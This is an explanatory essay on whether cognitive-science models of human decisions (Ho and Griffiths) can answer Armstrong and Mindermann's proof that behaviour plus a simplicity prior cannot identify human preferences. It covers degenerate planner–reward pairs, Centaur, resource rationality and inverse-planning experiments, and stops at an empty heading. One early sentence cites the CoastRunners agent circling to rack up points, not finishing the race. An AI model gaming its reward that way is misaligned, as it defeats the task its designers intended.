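# Can cognitive science tell a machine what people want? Ho and Griffiths's models of human decisions and the Armstrong–Mindermann impossibility result

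## What did Armstrong and Mindermann prove?

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring what a person wants from what they do. A machine looks for a goal that would explain the person's behaviour, and can then pursue that goal on their behalf. Every such method needs an assumption about how people's goals lead to their actions. The usual assumption is that people choose the best available action, apart from random mistakes. But psychologists have catalogued many systematic mistakes, which do not average out as random ones would.

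Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot supply a better assumption, even for a machine that knows the behaviour perfectly and prefers simple explanations. NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, published the paper in 2018. Cognitive science is an obvious place to look for help. *Cognitive Science as a Source of Forward and Inverse Models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2022) surveys for engineers what cognitive scientists know about how people decide and how they interpret each other's decisions. Ho and Griffiths did not write it as an answer to the theorem, and their September 2021 preprint neither cites Armstrong and Mindermann nor mentions their result. Any reply to the theorem drawn from the survey is therefore a reconstruction from its contents, not a claim that Ho and Griffiths make.

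### From behaviour to wants

Writing a machine's goal by hand often goes wrong. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, one trained agent never finished the course because it got a high score by circling and crashing instead. Copying people avoids that problem, but a machine that only imitates people cannot outdo them, and it has little to guide it when circumstances change. A goal is also usually a much shorter description of a task than the moves someone made to carry it out.

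Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person with three objects. The *reward function*, R, gives a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation, and stands for what the person wants. The *policy*, π, is the full description of what the person would do in every situation. Between them sits the *planner*, p, the rule that turns the person's reward function into a policy, with all the person's biases and limits built in. A *planner–reward pair* (p, R) is one way of splitting a policy into a planner and a reward function, and it is *compatible* with the policy if it yields exactly that policy:

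p(R) = π

Suppose a person is offered either $45 for certain or a 50% chance of $100, and takes the $45. The gamble is worth $50 on average. Let each dollar count for 0.01 of reward. One explanation is that the person only wants money. The $45 then has a reward of 0.45 and the gamble 0.50, and the person's planner has a bias towards certainty that lost them 0.05. Another explanation is that the person dislikes risk for its own sake. The gamble is then worth only, say, 0.40 to them, and their planner worked perfectly. Both pairs of reward and planner are compatible with the choice, but a machine choosing for this person would take the gamble under the first explanation and the $45 under the second.

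More observation often resolves the ambiguities that researchers in inverse reinforcement learning already knew about. Some of these are harmless anyway, because doubling every reward, or adding the same constant to all of them, doesn't change how the person ranks the options. Others come from having seen too little. For example, a machine can't tell from one choice whether the person would also have settled for $40. If the person chooses optimally, the machine can resolve this second kind by watching them in enough different environments.

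Observing more choices doesn't solve the problem if the person may be irrational. Offering them $35, $40, $50 and $55 against the same gamble will show how much they give up for certainty, but a dislike of risk and a bias towards certainty can produce identical answers to every offer. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine has perfect knowledge of the person's policy and the environment. It can already predict everything the person will do, so it has nothing left to learn by watching. The policy also covers speech. If the person says afterwards that they lost their nerve and really wanted the gamble, that is one more action, and the machine needs a reason to treat it as a true report.

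### Any reward function fits any behaviour

The first theorem has a one-line proof. Any reward function is compatible with the person's actual policy when paired with a planner that outputs that policy no matter what reward function it receives. For example, a reward of 1 for the gamble and −1 for the $45 fits the person who took the $45 if the planner's output doesn't depend on rewards. So compatibility alone cannot rule out any reward function.

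The same gap appears in terms of probability. To judge a reward function by behaviour, a learner needs the probability of that behaviour given the reward function, which is a sum over all possible planners:

P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) P(p)

The last term, P(p), is how likely each planner is before any behaviour is observed. The sum can't be calculated without it, and the behaviour does not provide it. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an example of David Hume's point that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" without a further premise.

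How much could a machine lose by acting in this ignorance? The measure is *regret*, the value lost, by a given reward function, through not acting optimally. Write V^π_R(s) for the total reward that a policy π can expect from situation s, and V*_R(s) for the most that any policy could expect. Then

Reg(π, R)(s) = V*_R(s) − V^π_R(s)

and whatever policy π the machine adopts,

max over R of Reg(π, R)(s) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)(s).

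For every policy, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest possible regret. In the choice between the $45 and the gamble, the largest possible regret is 2, which comes from taking an option worth −1 when the other was worth 1. A machine that always picks the same option risks a regret of 2. Choosing by coin toss lowers the worst-case expected regret to 1, and no other way of randomizing between the two options does better.

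Tom Everitt and colleagues had already proved the bound in 2017 for machines that receive a corrupted reward signal. Armstrong and Mindermann apply it to human behaviour, which they treat as a corrupted version of ideal behaviour. In the conference's published reviews of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), one referee saw little novelty in this part and urged them to emphasise the next part instead.

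### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

Computer scientists know many results of this kind, called No Free Lunch theorems, and can usually get around them with a *simplicity prior*, a formal version of Occam's razor that gives more credence to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. A planner that ignores its input looks contrived, so a simplicity prior would seem to give it little credence.

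Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a thing. They give three *degenerate pairs*, which are compatible and simple but absurd as accounts of what a person wants. The last row of the table is a different case, which reverses the first sensible account of the $45 choice, the money-lover with a bias towards certainty.

| Pair | Reward for the $45 | Reward for the gamble | What the planner does | The person, on this account |
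|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner, zero reward: (p_π, 0) | 0 | 0 | Outputs the observed policy whatever the reward | Wants nothing at all |
| Greedy planner: (p_g, R_π) | 1 | 0 | Picks the highest immediate reward | Wants to do exactly what they do |
| Anti-greedy planner: (−p_g, −R_π) | −1 | 0 | Picks the lowest immediate reward | Always does what they like least |
| Negated pair: (−p, −R) | −0.45 | −0.50 | Treats each reward as its opposite, then plans as before | Hates money and keeps earning it |

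All four yield the $45. The argument that the three degenerate pairs are close to the shortest descriptions has two steps. First, a program for the shortest compatible pair becomes a program for the policy with one more instruction, which applies the planner to the reward function. Second, a program for the policy becomes a program for any of the degenerate pairs with a few more instructions. The indifferent pair needs a planner that ignores its input and outputs the policy, and a reward function that is zero everywhere. The greedy pair needs a reward function that returns 1 if the action is the one the policy outputs and 0 if not, and a planner that searches for the largest reward. The anti-greedy pair adds two minus signs to the greedy pair. Each degenerate pair is therefore longer than the shortest compatible pair by at most a small constant, c.

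Negation is simpler still. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner by −p(R) = p(−R). It follows that −p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π, so whenever the pair (p, R) is compatible with π, so is (−p, −R), which adds only two minus signs. In the $45 case, the person who hates money even chooses correctly by their own standards, since −0.45 is better than −0.50. The account becomes absurd when the same person cashes a pay cheque, and a machine that accepted it would try to help them by giving away their savings.

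The result depends on the programming language. Someone could rig a language so that the sensible pair has the one-character name "0" and every other pair takes millions of characters to write, and in that language the result is false. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict it to "reasonable" languages, in which the conversions just described add at most c to the length of a description, for some c that seems intuitively low. Ordinary languages seem to qualify, since a short loop can find a largest number. But nobody has a settled definition of a reasonable language, and the size of c matters because the number of programs within c bits of the shortest can grow exponentially with c. If c were large, being among them would mean little. The same referee raised this problem with the draft and asked for an upper bound on c, which the published paper does not give. I would not put much weight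 on the rigged languages, though, because whoever builds one must already know the sensible pair.

In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann try two measures that penalise computing time as well as length, and neither helps. The indifferent planner runs the policy once, so it is about as fast as the policy itself. The greedy pair looks slower because its planner checks every action, and each check runs the whole policy again. But the other two pairs can be about as fast if the planner may read the reward function's source code, because it can then find the policy inside and run it directly. Limiting the complexity of only one half of the pair also fails, because the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward function and the greedy pair has a trivial planner. Requiring both halves to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but one could get around this rule by dividing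 situations into two groups with a simple test and using the indifferent pair in one group and the greedy pair in the other.

### What remains a conjecture

The argument so far shows that absurd pairs lie near the minimum, but the sensible pair could lie there too. If it were the shortest, a strong enough preference for simplicity might still select it. Armstrong and Mindermann think it is not close to the shortest, but they state this as a conjecture and call their arguments for it mostly qualitative.

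Armstrong and Mindermann's main argument is that a sensible pair has to contain more detail than a degenerate one. It must specify the size of the person's mistake in each of the countless choices in the policy, such as 0.05 for the $45 choice, and real biases are intricate. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair must get all of that right. The degenerate pairs need no such detail because under them the person either never errs or errs by the same amount every time. Armstrong and Mindermann add that human judgements of rationality vary, which suggests that the policy alone does not determine them. They also point out that thousands of years of thought about rationality have produced no simple method for working out what people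 want from how they behave.

The draft sent to the referees had a theorem where the published version has the conjecture. The theorem rested on a formal assumption that the facts about bias add enough information to the policy. The referee who asked for a bound on c called that assumption strong and unjustified, but the authors' explanation later persuaded the referee.

Critics have challenged this point. They argue that a sensible pair can be enormously complex and still be the shortest way to produce the policy, because the policy is enormously complex too. If people really do act by planning towards things they want, the shortest program for their behaviour may contain the planner and the wants. Each degenerate pair contains the policy, so it would contain that program as well and be slightly longer. They also say the argument proves too much, because a similar one could be made about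 physics, where few people conclude that Occam's razor is useless. Physicists explain events by laws plus initial conditions, and one can build degenerate versions of those: empty initial conditions with a law that lists everything that happens, or initial conditions that contain the whole history with a law that does nothing.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post by one of the theorem's two authors, imagines a rival to general relativity in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as Einstein's equations require. No evidence will ever separate the two theories, but a physicist could use either to make predictions. I think this comparison is the weaker half of the argument, because two accounts of a person's wants can also agree on every prediction, yet a machine that acts on one will do very different things from a machine that acts on the other. A commenter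 on the post suggests that a person might drink coffee by mistake and would rather not, or that the same person might abstain from heroin by mistake and would really like some. With a suitable theory of the person's errors, either story fits everything they do.

The other half of the objection holds up better. The defence of the conjecture is that a sensible pair generates both the policy and a map of the person's errors, so it must be longer than a program for the policy alone unless the map follows from the policy by some simple rule. Nobody has found such a rule. The critics reply that this assumes what it should prove, because if the sensible pair is what produces the behaviour, the map adds no length to the program. I think they are right that the conjecture is open.

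The negated pair remains a problem even if the sensible pair is the shortest of all. The two differ in length by only a few symbols, and Occam's razor has only that difference to separate them. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves the credence, so a ten-bit difference would favour the shorter pair by about a thousand to one. But it is hard to see why the right pair should be the shorter one. "Pick the largest" and "pick the smallest" are equally short instructions, as are "count the dollars gained" and "count the dollars lost". Which version is shorter seems to depend on arbitrary features of the language they are written in.

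### What the authors ask for

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that the project is hopeless. Assuming that people are rational apart from random slips is too strong, and a preference for simplicity is too weak, but many other assumptions lie between the two. A machine needs a *normative assumption*, which is an assumption about what people want, or about what counts as a mistake, that behaviour alone cannot establish. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must already share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about what others want. An appendix sketches one possible source, the inner workings of a poker player's decision. Armstrong and Mindermann are doubtful about resource rationality, the theory that people make the best use of limited time, attention and computation.

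They ask for as few such assumptions as possible, hoping that a machine could infer the rest from enough data. Excluding just the three degenerate pairs would not be enough, because others nearly as bad would take their place, and anyone who kept excluding them would end up writing out the sensible pair by hand. In the $45 case, the assumption could be very short. The machine would choose the gamble if it assumed that "paying for certainty is a mistake", and the $45 if it assumed that "people's attitudes to risk are part of what they want".

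## Can models of how people decide settle what people want?

Psychologists have spent decades studying how people choose between gambles, so they might seem the right people to say whether paying for certainty is a mistake. Engineers can use their theories as *forward models*, which predict a person's decisions from that person's beliefs, goals and limits. Ho and Griffiths say a forward model should be accurate, meaning that it predicts well what people do in a given setting, and generalizable, meaning that an engineer can apply it in settings nobody has studied.

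Researchers' models of human decisions have tended to be either general or accurate, but not both. Expected utility theory, in which people choose whatever has the highest average value to them, applies to any decision once we know how much a person values each outcome. But people regularly violate it. From the 1970s, Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky and others catalogued the shortcuts people use instead. Their catalogue describes particular situations well, but it is hard to predict which shortcut people will use in a new one.

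### Accuracy

Researchers usually test the accuracy of decision models on choices between two gambles. In the 2015 Choice Prediction Competition, entrants saw how often people chose each gamble in 90 pairs, then predicted how often people would choose each gamble in new pairs. Models from psychologists and economists tended to beat off-the-shelf machine learning, and the winner combined several known shortcuts. But 90 examples are very few for a learning algorithm, and in a later competition with 210 pairs, fairly generic machine learning did better than the psychological theories.

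Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, collected choices on 9,831 pairs. They wrote each classic theory as a formula with a gap in it, and let a neural network fill the gap with whatever function fitted best. The formulas share a choice rule called softmax:

P(A) = exp{η V(A)} / (exp{η V(A)} + exp{η V(B)})

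Here P(A) is the probability that a person chooses gamble A over gamble B, V is the value of a gamble, and η sets how reliably people choose the gamble with the higher value. At η = 0 they choose at random. The theories differ over V. Writing x for the payoffs and q for their probabilities,

Expected utility theory: V(A) = Σᵢ qᵢ u(xᵢ)

Prospect theory: V(A) = Σᵢ w(qᵢ) u(xᵢ)

The utility function, u, turns a payoff into its value to the person. Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979, adds a function w that turns each probability into the weight the person gives it. Someone might treat a 1% chance as if it were 3%, for example.

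Peterson and colleagues trained an unconstrained network, which, unlike these formulas, can combine all the payoffs and probabilities of both gambles in any way. It predicted best, partly because the value people put on one gamble depends on the other gamble. A "mixture of theories", which blends two utility functions and two weighting functions in proportions that vary from pair to pair, predicted nearly as well. The percentages below are the share of pairs in which each model picked the gamble that most people picked.

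| Model | Share correct | What might stand for the person's wants |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility theory | 81.41% | One utility function |
| Prospect theory | 82.33% | One utility function, perhaps with the probability weights |
| Mixture of theories | 84.15% | Two utility functions and two sets of weights, blended differently for each pair |
| Unconstrained network | 84.81% | No separate part |

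As the models improve, it gets harder to identify which parts of them represent what people want. One of the mixture's utility functions treats gains and losses alike, and the other gives losses more weight. A machine using the mixture would have to decide whether to respect or correct people's fear of losses. When every outcome of one gamble beats every outcome of the other, the mixture bypasses its utility functions and uses a fixed probability that people will pick the worse gamble. Nearly everyone would call that choice a mistake, but the fitted probability doesn't identify it as one.

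Centaur, a more recent forward model, covers far more than gambles. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), including Griffiths and Peterson, further trained the language model Llama 3.1 on plain-English transcripts of 160 psychological experiments, with over 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than specialised psychological models did in all but one experiment. On (geometric) average, it gave the choice a person made a probability of about 64%, against about 57% for the specialised models. It also coped with a new cover story and with an extra option in a familiar task.

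Critics doubt that Centaur is a model of the mind. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur played like a human when it ran through three experiments by itself, but *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) reported worse results. In one of its tasks, one slot machine pays out 80% of the time and another 20%, and the odds swap after 50 rounds. People switch machines several rounds after the swap. Centaur switched only weakly, and in some runs it never switched. Namazova and colleagues point out that a model that repeats a person's last choice can predict most choices in such a task, even though it contains no goal.

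Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, deleted the instructions from four tasks or replaced them with misleading ones. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models, which suggests that it relies partly on patterns in the sequence of answers. It predicted best with the original instructions, so it was using them too. Some newer evidence favours Centaur. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents used Centaur in place of human participants, and theories based on its answers carried over to human experiments that the researchers had held back for testing.

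If engineers fixed every fault of this kind, Centaur would be a perfect copy of the human policy, which Armstrong and Mindermann give their machine at the start. The objection in *Not Even Wrong*, by Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), would still apply. They argue that Centaur could learn almost any regular pattern, including ones that no human shows, such as memories that become easier to recall as time passes. Its success is therefore weak evidence about what goes on in people's heads.

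Reichman, Peterson and Griffiths (2024) show in *Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions* that extracting a utility function from such a network may be computationally intractable. For some kinds of problem, an algorithm can quickly find a model that predicts well, but finding an equally good model of a particular, interpretable form would take impossibly long. Unlimited computing power would remove this practical barrier, but it would not help with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

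### Generalizability

Expected utility theory asks too much of people, since nobody can work out every consequence of every option. Resource rationality keeps the idea that people do as well as they can, but it counts thinking as a cost. Ho and Griffiths describe the result as a decision problem about thinking. At each step, a person can perform one more mental operation, which costs something and may reveal more about the options, or can stop and act on what they know. The best strategy maximises

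E[u(chosen option) − total cost of thinking]

where E stands for the expected value. This is a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of a series of choices under uncertainty, except that the actions are mental. The same recipe yields predictions for any new task, once a researcher has specified what people value, which mental operations they can perform and what each one costs.

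*Fixation patterns in simple choice reflect optimal information sampling* (Callaway, Rangel and Griffiths, 2021) applies the recipe to choices between snacks. People choose between two or three snacks while an eye tracker records where they look. In the model, each moment spent looking at a snack gives a noisy reading of its value to the person, drawn from a bell curve centred on the true value. The person uses these readings to estimate how good each snack is, and repeatedly decides whether to keep looking and where. Callaway and colleagues found that the best strategy is to look at snacks whose estimated values are both high and uncertain. Learning more about a snack that already seems bad is of little use, because the person is unlikely to choose it. This would explain why people look longer at the snacks they value more.

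Some familiar biases also make sense as ways to save mental effort. For instance, people pay too much attention to a gamble's most extreme outcomes. When someone can imagine only a few of the possible outcomes, this habit makes their estimates of the gamble's value steadier, though somewhat distorted.

### The same predictions with different wants

A forward model is in effect a proposal about the planner. Better prediction cannot show that the proposal is right about what people want, because the absurd planner–reward pairs predict perfectly too. The softmax rule gives a simple demonstration. Replace u with −u, so that the person hates money, and η with −η, so that they tend to choose whichever gamble they value less. Then

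(−η) × Σᵢ w(qᵢ)(−u(xᵢ)) = η × Σᵢ w(qᵢ) u(xᵢ)

and every choice probability stays the same. It makes no difference whether the researchers have 90 pairs of gambles or 9,831. They can exclude the money-hater by requiring η to be positive, and nobody is likely to object. But the requirement amounts to assuming that people tend to choose what they want more, which is a normative assumption, and the data contribute nothing to it.

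Common sense settles the sign, but it helps less with the person who took $45 over a 50% chance of $100. Suppose the best-fitting model for this person has linear utility, u(x) = x, and gives a 50% chance a weight of 0.42. The model then values the gamble at 0.42 × 100 = 42 and the sure sum at 45, and correctly predicts that the person will usually take the $45. It fits equally well whether the weighting is a mistake or part of what the person wants, but a machine acting for them should choose differently in each case. If the weighting is a mistake, the machine should take the gamble, which is worth 50 to them, compared with 45 for the sure sum. If the weighting is part of what they want, because a risky dollar is worth less to them, the machine should take the $45, since the gamble is worth only 42 to them.

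Offering the person other odds and other sums could show whether their caution comes from low weights on probabilities or from a utility function that flattens out for large sums. But the flattening, too, could reflect either what the person wants or a mistake. Peterson and colleagues call their model descriptive and say that turning it into a normative one may take further human ingenuity.

The rules of rationality don't settle the question either, because people disagree about them. In the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles, many people make choices that no utility function can explain unless we assume they also distort the probabilities. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Paul Slovic and Tversky asked people which choices were rational. Their answers differed, and some people changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

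Researchers who compare Centaur's errors with people's also have to decide what counts as an error. In the two-step task, participants can plan ahead using what they know about how the task works, or they can repeat whatever was rewarded before. The odds of a reward keep changing, so there is no list of correct answers. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) counts any shift from planning towards repetition as suboptimal. This definition is sensible, but a participant who finds planning tiresome and the reward small might not accept it.

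### Where the assumptions come in

Forward models can still help, because researchers in a laboratory can start with a reward function instead of inferring one. In an experiment on gambles, they pay the participants and assume that the participants want the money, which rules out the money-hater. They can estimate the planner, including its biases, from this reward function and the participants' policy. An engineer could then use that planner outside the laboratory to infer what someone wants from their choice of mortgage.

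The first step depends on participants wanting the payoffs. Peterson and colleagues paid each participant according to one randomly selected gamble, and a sample lottery in Binz and colleagues' paper adds the winnings to the participant's bonus. Payment makes the assumption reasonable, but participants may also enjoy gambling or want to finish quickly. In the $45 case, the weight of 0.42 has to be a mistake if participants want only money, but it may not be if they also dislike risk. Experiments on snacks usually depend on a similar assumption, that participants honestly rate how much they like each snack.

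The second step works only if people use the same planner outside the laboratory. Experiments show how people pursue a narrow range of goals, often small sums of money. Someone who underweights a 50% chance of winning $100 might treat a 50% chance of surviving an operation differently, and an engineer could not check this by watching, because the person's reward function in that setting is unknown. Engineers who train AI systems on people's stated preferences face the same difficulty, because they have to assume some model of how people form those preferences. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tested whether they could instead influence people to express their preferences in the way the model assumes. Success would make the assumption more accurate for that task, though not necessarily for the rest of a person's life.

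Resource rationality adds the assumption that people use their limited minds well, which could settle the $45 case. If the weight of 0.42 comes from a quick, easy way of estimating what the gamble is worth, it reflects the effort of thinking rather than a dislike of risk. A machine can multiply 0.5 by 100 almost effortlessly, so it should take the gamble. However, this conclusion depends on which demands on time and effort the researcher includes in the model. Orr and colleagues observe that "bounded rationality" is meaningful only if someone specifies the bounds. If researchers can choose those demands freely, they can make almost any behaviour look optimal.

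Armstrong and Mindermann raise a different objection. They allow that many biases might be optimal in our ancestors' environments for a mind with limited computing power. But they think this would be extremely difficult to show in practice, and that the approach assumes people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's. That assumption is false, since people use contraception, for example, to avoid having children.

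I don't think this objection applies to the models that Ho and Griffiths review. Callaway and colleagues model a snack's value to the person choosing it, and researchers who study gambles start from the payoffs. Neither group asks what would have helped an ancestor have more children. But this reply depends on the earlier assumptions about payoffs and ratings, and it answers only part of the objection. If natural selection produced a mental shortcut, it did so because the shortcut helped people survive and reproduce, and the same shortcut may serve their own goals badly. The claim that people use their minds well is easier to defend for habits they have learned by pursuing things they want.

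### Looking inside the decision

The theorem covers what people do but not how they come to do it, so it might not apply to *process data*, which is evidence of how a person reached a decision, such as gaze and response time. Such data contain information that choices leave out. Centaur predicts choices well, but its reaction times differed considerably from people's in tests by the psychologist Jeffery Bowers and colleagues, described in the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*.

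Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the possibility with a game of poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls instead of folding. She may want the money, in which case she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls because it is above 50%. Or she may want Bob and hope to flatter him by letting him win, in which case she estimates her chance from his confident manner and calls because it is below 50%. The two reward functions are exact opposites and lead to the same action, but the procedures differ, so someone who could see which one Alice was using could apparently tell what she wanted.

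This works only if the observer knows what the quantities inside Alice's procedure mean. If the number labelled "chance of winning" in the second procedure actually tracks her chance of losing, then she calls when she thinks she is unlikely to lose, so she wants the money. A programmer may have labelled the variables in a piece of software, but the brain has no such labels, and it may have no separate part that represents what a person wants.

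Gaze has a further weakness as evidence, because eye movements are also behaviour. The policy can include them, along with pauses, and the theorem then applies to this larger policy. Someone could dislike every snack exactly as much as Callaway and colleagues' participant likes it, look longest at the snacks they expect to hate, and pick the worst. Their gaze and choices would be identical to the participant's. Process data do strengthen the hope that the shortest program for a person's behaviour contains the real planner. A whole decision is harder to reproduce than its outcome without something like the real mechanism, though the snack-hater has that same mechanism with the signs reversed.

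Even among sensible accounts, it is not obvious how to interpret gaze. In *Optimal policy for attention-modulated decisions explains human fixation behavior*, Jang, Sharma and Drugowitsch (2021) built a different optimal model, in which attention makes information more reliable. It also reproduces known links between what people look at and what they choose. *Multiattribute Decision-making in Macaques Relies on Direct Attribute Comparisons* describes two monkeys that chose between drinks, each represented on a screen by one bar for its sweetness and another for the probability of receiving it. One monkey preferred to look at the sweetness bars and the other at the probability bars, but both used both kinds of information to choose.

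An eye tracker at the poker table would have the same limits. If Alice keeps looking at Bob, she may be in love with him or checking whether he is bluffing. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that in practice people could tell which by watching her in other situations, such as a hand in which she already knew Bob's cards. But they add that anyone who does this is already making many normative assumptions.

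## Can the way people read each other supply the missing assumption?

People who watched Alice play poker all evening would probably come to agree about whether she wanted the money or wanted Bob. The theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer from such agreement that people share assumptions they did not learn by watching each other.

This suggests studying the observers instead of Alice. The second half of Ho and Griffiths's survey reviews mathematical models of *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what others think and want. These *inverse models* infer beliefs and goals from decisions. A model of the observers only has to match their judgements, which researchers can collect by asking. Researchers cannot confirm from Alice's behaviour that a model of her planner is true.

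### From a path to a goal

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that people consider how someone would act if they had each possible goal, and compare this with what the person actually did. Bayes' rule turns the comparison into probabilities:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The last term is how likely each goal seemed beforehand. The term before it comes from a model of planning in which every step carries a penalty and people usually, but not always, take the route with the smallest total penalty.

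Suppose a woman is crossing a park to either a café or a library, and both seem equally likely. She can walk round a wall or go through a gap in it. The café is 10 minutes away if she walks round and 11 through the gap. The library is 13 minutes away if she walks round and 10 through the gap. Give each route a weight of exp(−β × minutes), where β sets how reliably she prefers short routes, and let β be 1. Her chance of walking round the wall is then

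if she wants the café: e⁻¹⁰ / (e⁻¹⁰ + e⁻¹¹) ≈ 0.73

if she wants the library: e⁻¹³ / (e⁻¹³ + e⁻¹⁰) ≈ 0.05

She walks round, so the probability that she wants the café is 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.05), or about 94%.

A second observer thinks people prefer long routes, and so sets β at −1. The two chances become 0.27 and 0.95, and this observer concludes with 78% confidence that she wants the library. Both observers saw the same walk and applied Bayes' rule correctly, but they assumed different planners.

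Baker and colleagues tested whether people reason like the first observer. In one experiment, 16 people watched 99 short animations of a dot moving through a maze towards one of three letters, and rated how likely each letter was to be its goal. In another, 16 people saw a longer path and judged what the dot's goal had been at an earlier point. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average ratings, where 1 is a perfect match.

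| What the model assumes | Judging the current goal | Judging an earlier goal |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| A goal that may change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| A fixed goal, perhaps with a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Only the latest move matters | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The last model is a simple rule of thumb, and it does almost as well as the best one. The two differ on paths like the walk in the park. When the dot went round a wall that had a gap, and its latest moves suited A and B equally, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B. The rule of thumb predicts about equal ratings. So people notice when someone doesn't take a shortcut. The high correlations are weaker evidence that individual observers agree, because averaging the ratings hides differences between observers.

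Baker and colleagues also told their participants that the dots were intelligent aliens, each heading for a goal, so the instructions supplied part of the normative assumption. But people seem to make that assumption without prompting. In studies that Baker and colleagues cite, infants aged six to twelve months watched shapes move efficiently towards a target, and expected them to take the most efficient new route when the obstacles changed.

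### Allowing for mistakes

An observer who expects efficient action apart from random slips will misread people whose mistakes are systematic. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) presents a model of an observer who allows for false beliefs and temptation. To model temptation, it divides the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k sets the person's impatience. If k is 1 and the delay is in days, $100 today beats $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 now. But $110 in 31 days beats $100 in 30 days, because they are worth about $3.44 and $3.23 now. Someone like this may set out for a vegetarian café and change their mind on passing a doughnut shop. Someone who foresees the temptation may take a longer route to avoid the shop.

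Human observers reason in similar ways, up to a point. Evans and colleagues showed 120 people a diner who had twice chosen the café but then ended up in the doughnut shop. They rated giving in to temptation as the most plausible explanation. Other people, who didn't know the diner's history, more often suggested that the diner liked that shop or didn't know about a nearer one. In a third experiment, 50 people saw a diner choose the doughnut shop twice and take the longer route to the café once. Only 27 of them (54%) concluded that the diner preferred the café, a conclusion to which the model gave a probability of 59%.

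Evans and colleagues count the third result in the model's favour because most people agreed with it. But a split of 27 to 23 is little help to a machine that has to choose the diner's lunch. The split suggests that observers don't share a firm assumption about whether yielding to temptation is a mistake. The model does make such an assumption, because it treats the diner's real preference as the value of each meal before any discount for delay.

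People can also fail because they don't plan far enough ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) points out that even 18-month-old infants try to help adults whose plans have failed. The paper models people who plan a few steps, carry them out and then plan again. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) added slips of action and muddled goals, and compared the model with human observers.

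In one of their mazes, a character wanted a red gem behind two locked doors. It used its key on the first door without collecting the other keys, and got stuck. Observers recognised the red gem as the goal as soon as the first door opened, although they knew the character would never reach it. A model that allowed only for random slips shifted towards a yellow gem, the only one still within reach. In a second task, a character stacked lettered blocks to spell "paer". Observers took this for a failed "pear", whereas the simpler model favoured "reap". Across all examples, the full model's correlation with average human judgements was 0.87 in the mazes and 0.86 in the spelling task, although simpler models did slightly better on some kinds of mistake.

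The observers were worse at explaining what had gone wrong. When there was a mistake, 81% noticed it in the mazes and 70% in the spelling task, but they correctly identified slips of action only 20% of the time. People apparently use assumptions about error that they cannot put into words. An engineer who wants to make those assumptions explicit may therefore do better to fit a model to people's inferences than to ask them how they think mistakes happen.

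However, the experiments leave out the absurd explanations. Alanqary and colleagues decided in advance what each character wanted, and observers chose the goal from three gems or five words, so they could not answer that the character had wanted to get stuck.

Response times give observers something else to interpret. Gates, Callaway and colleagues (2021), in *A rational model of people's inferences about others' preferences*, start from a standard model in which evidence, x, builds up in favour of option a or option b:

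dx = β(uₐ − u_b) dt + σ dW

Here uₐ and u_b are how much the person likes each option, β is how sensitive they are to the difference, and σ dW is random noise. The person chooses when the evidence reaches a threshold, so a strong preference usually produces a quick decision. An observer can therefore use the speed of a decision to infer how strong the preference was. Gates and colleagues showed 415 people videos of someone taking 3, 5, 7 or 9 seconds to choose between two bowls. Participants rated the strength of the chooser's preference from 0 (none) to 50 (strong), and their ratings fell by about 2.9 points for each extra second. They could also infer that someone who quickly picked A over B, and slowly picked A over C, would choose C over B. They took into account whether the chooser was being cautious or careless.

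Forty of the 415 participants ignored the timing and always inferred the strongest possible preference. Gates and colleagues had excluded another 66 people for saying more than once that the chooser preferred the item they had left behind. Most of them probably weren't paying attention. But the exclusion rule used the assumption that people choose what they prefer as a test of attention, so the study can't show how many people share that assumption.

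In a later experiment, observers watched other people make decisions and then predicted their future choices. According to PsyPost's *Decision speed*, the observers' response times mirrored those of the people they had watched, as if they were putting themselves in the other person's place. If so, people may share assumptions about each other partly because their minds are similar, and a machine would have to get those assumptions in some other way.

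### Showing what one wants

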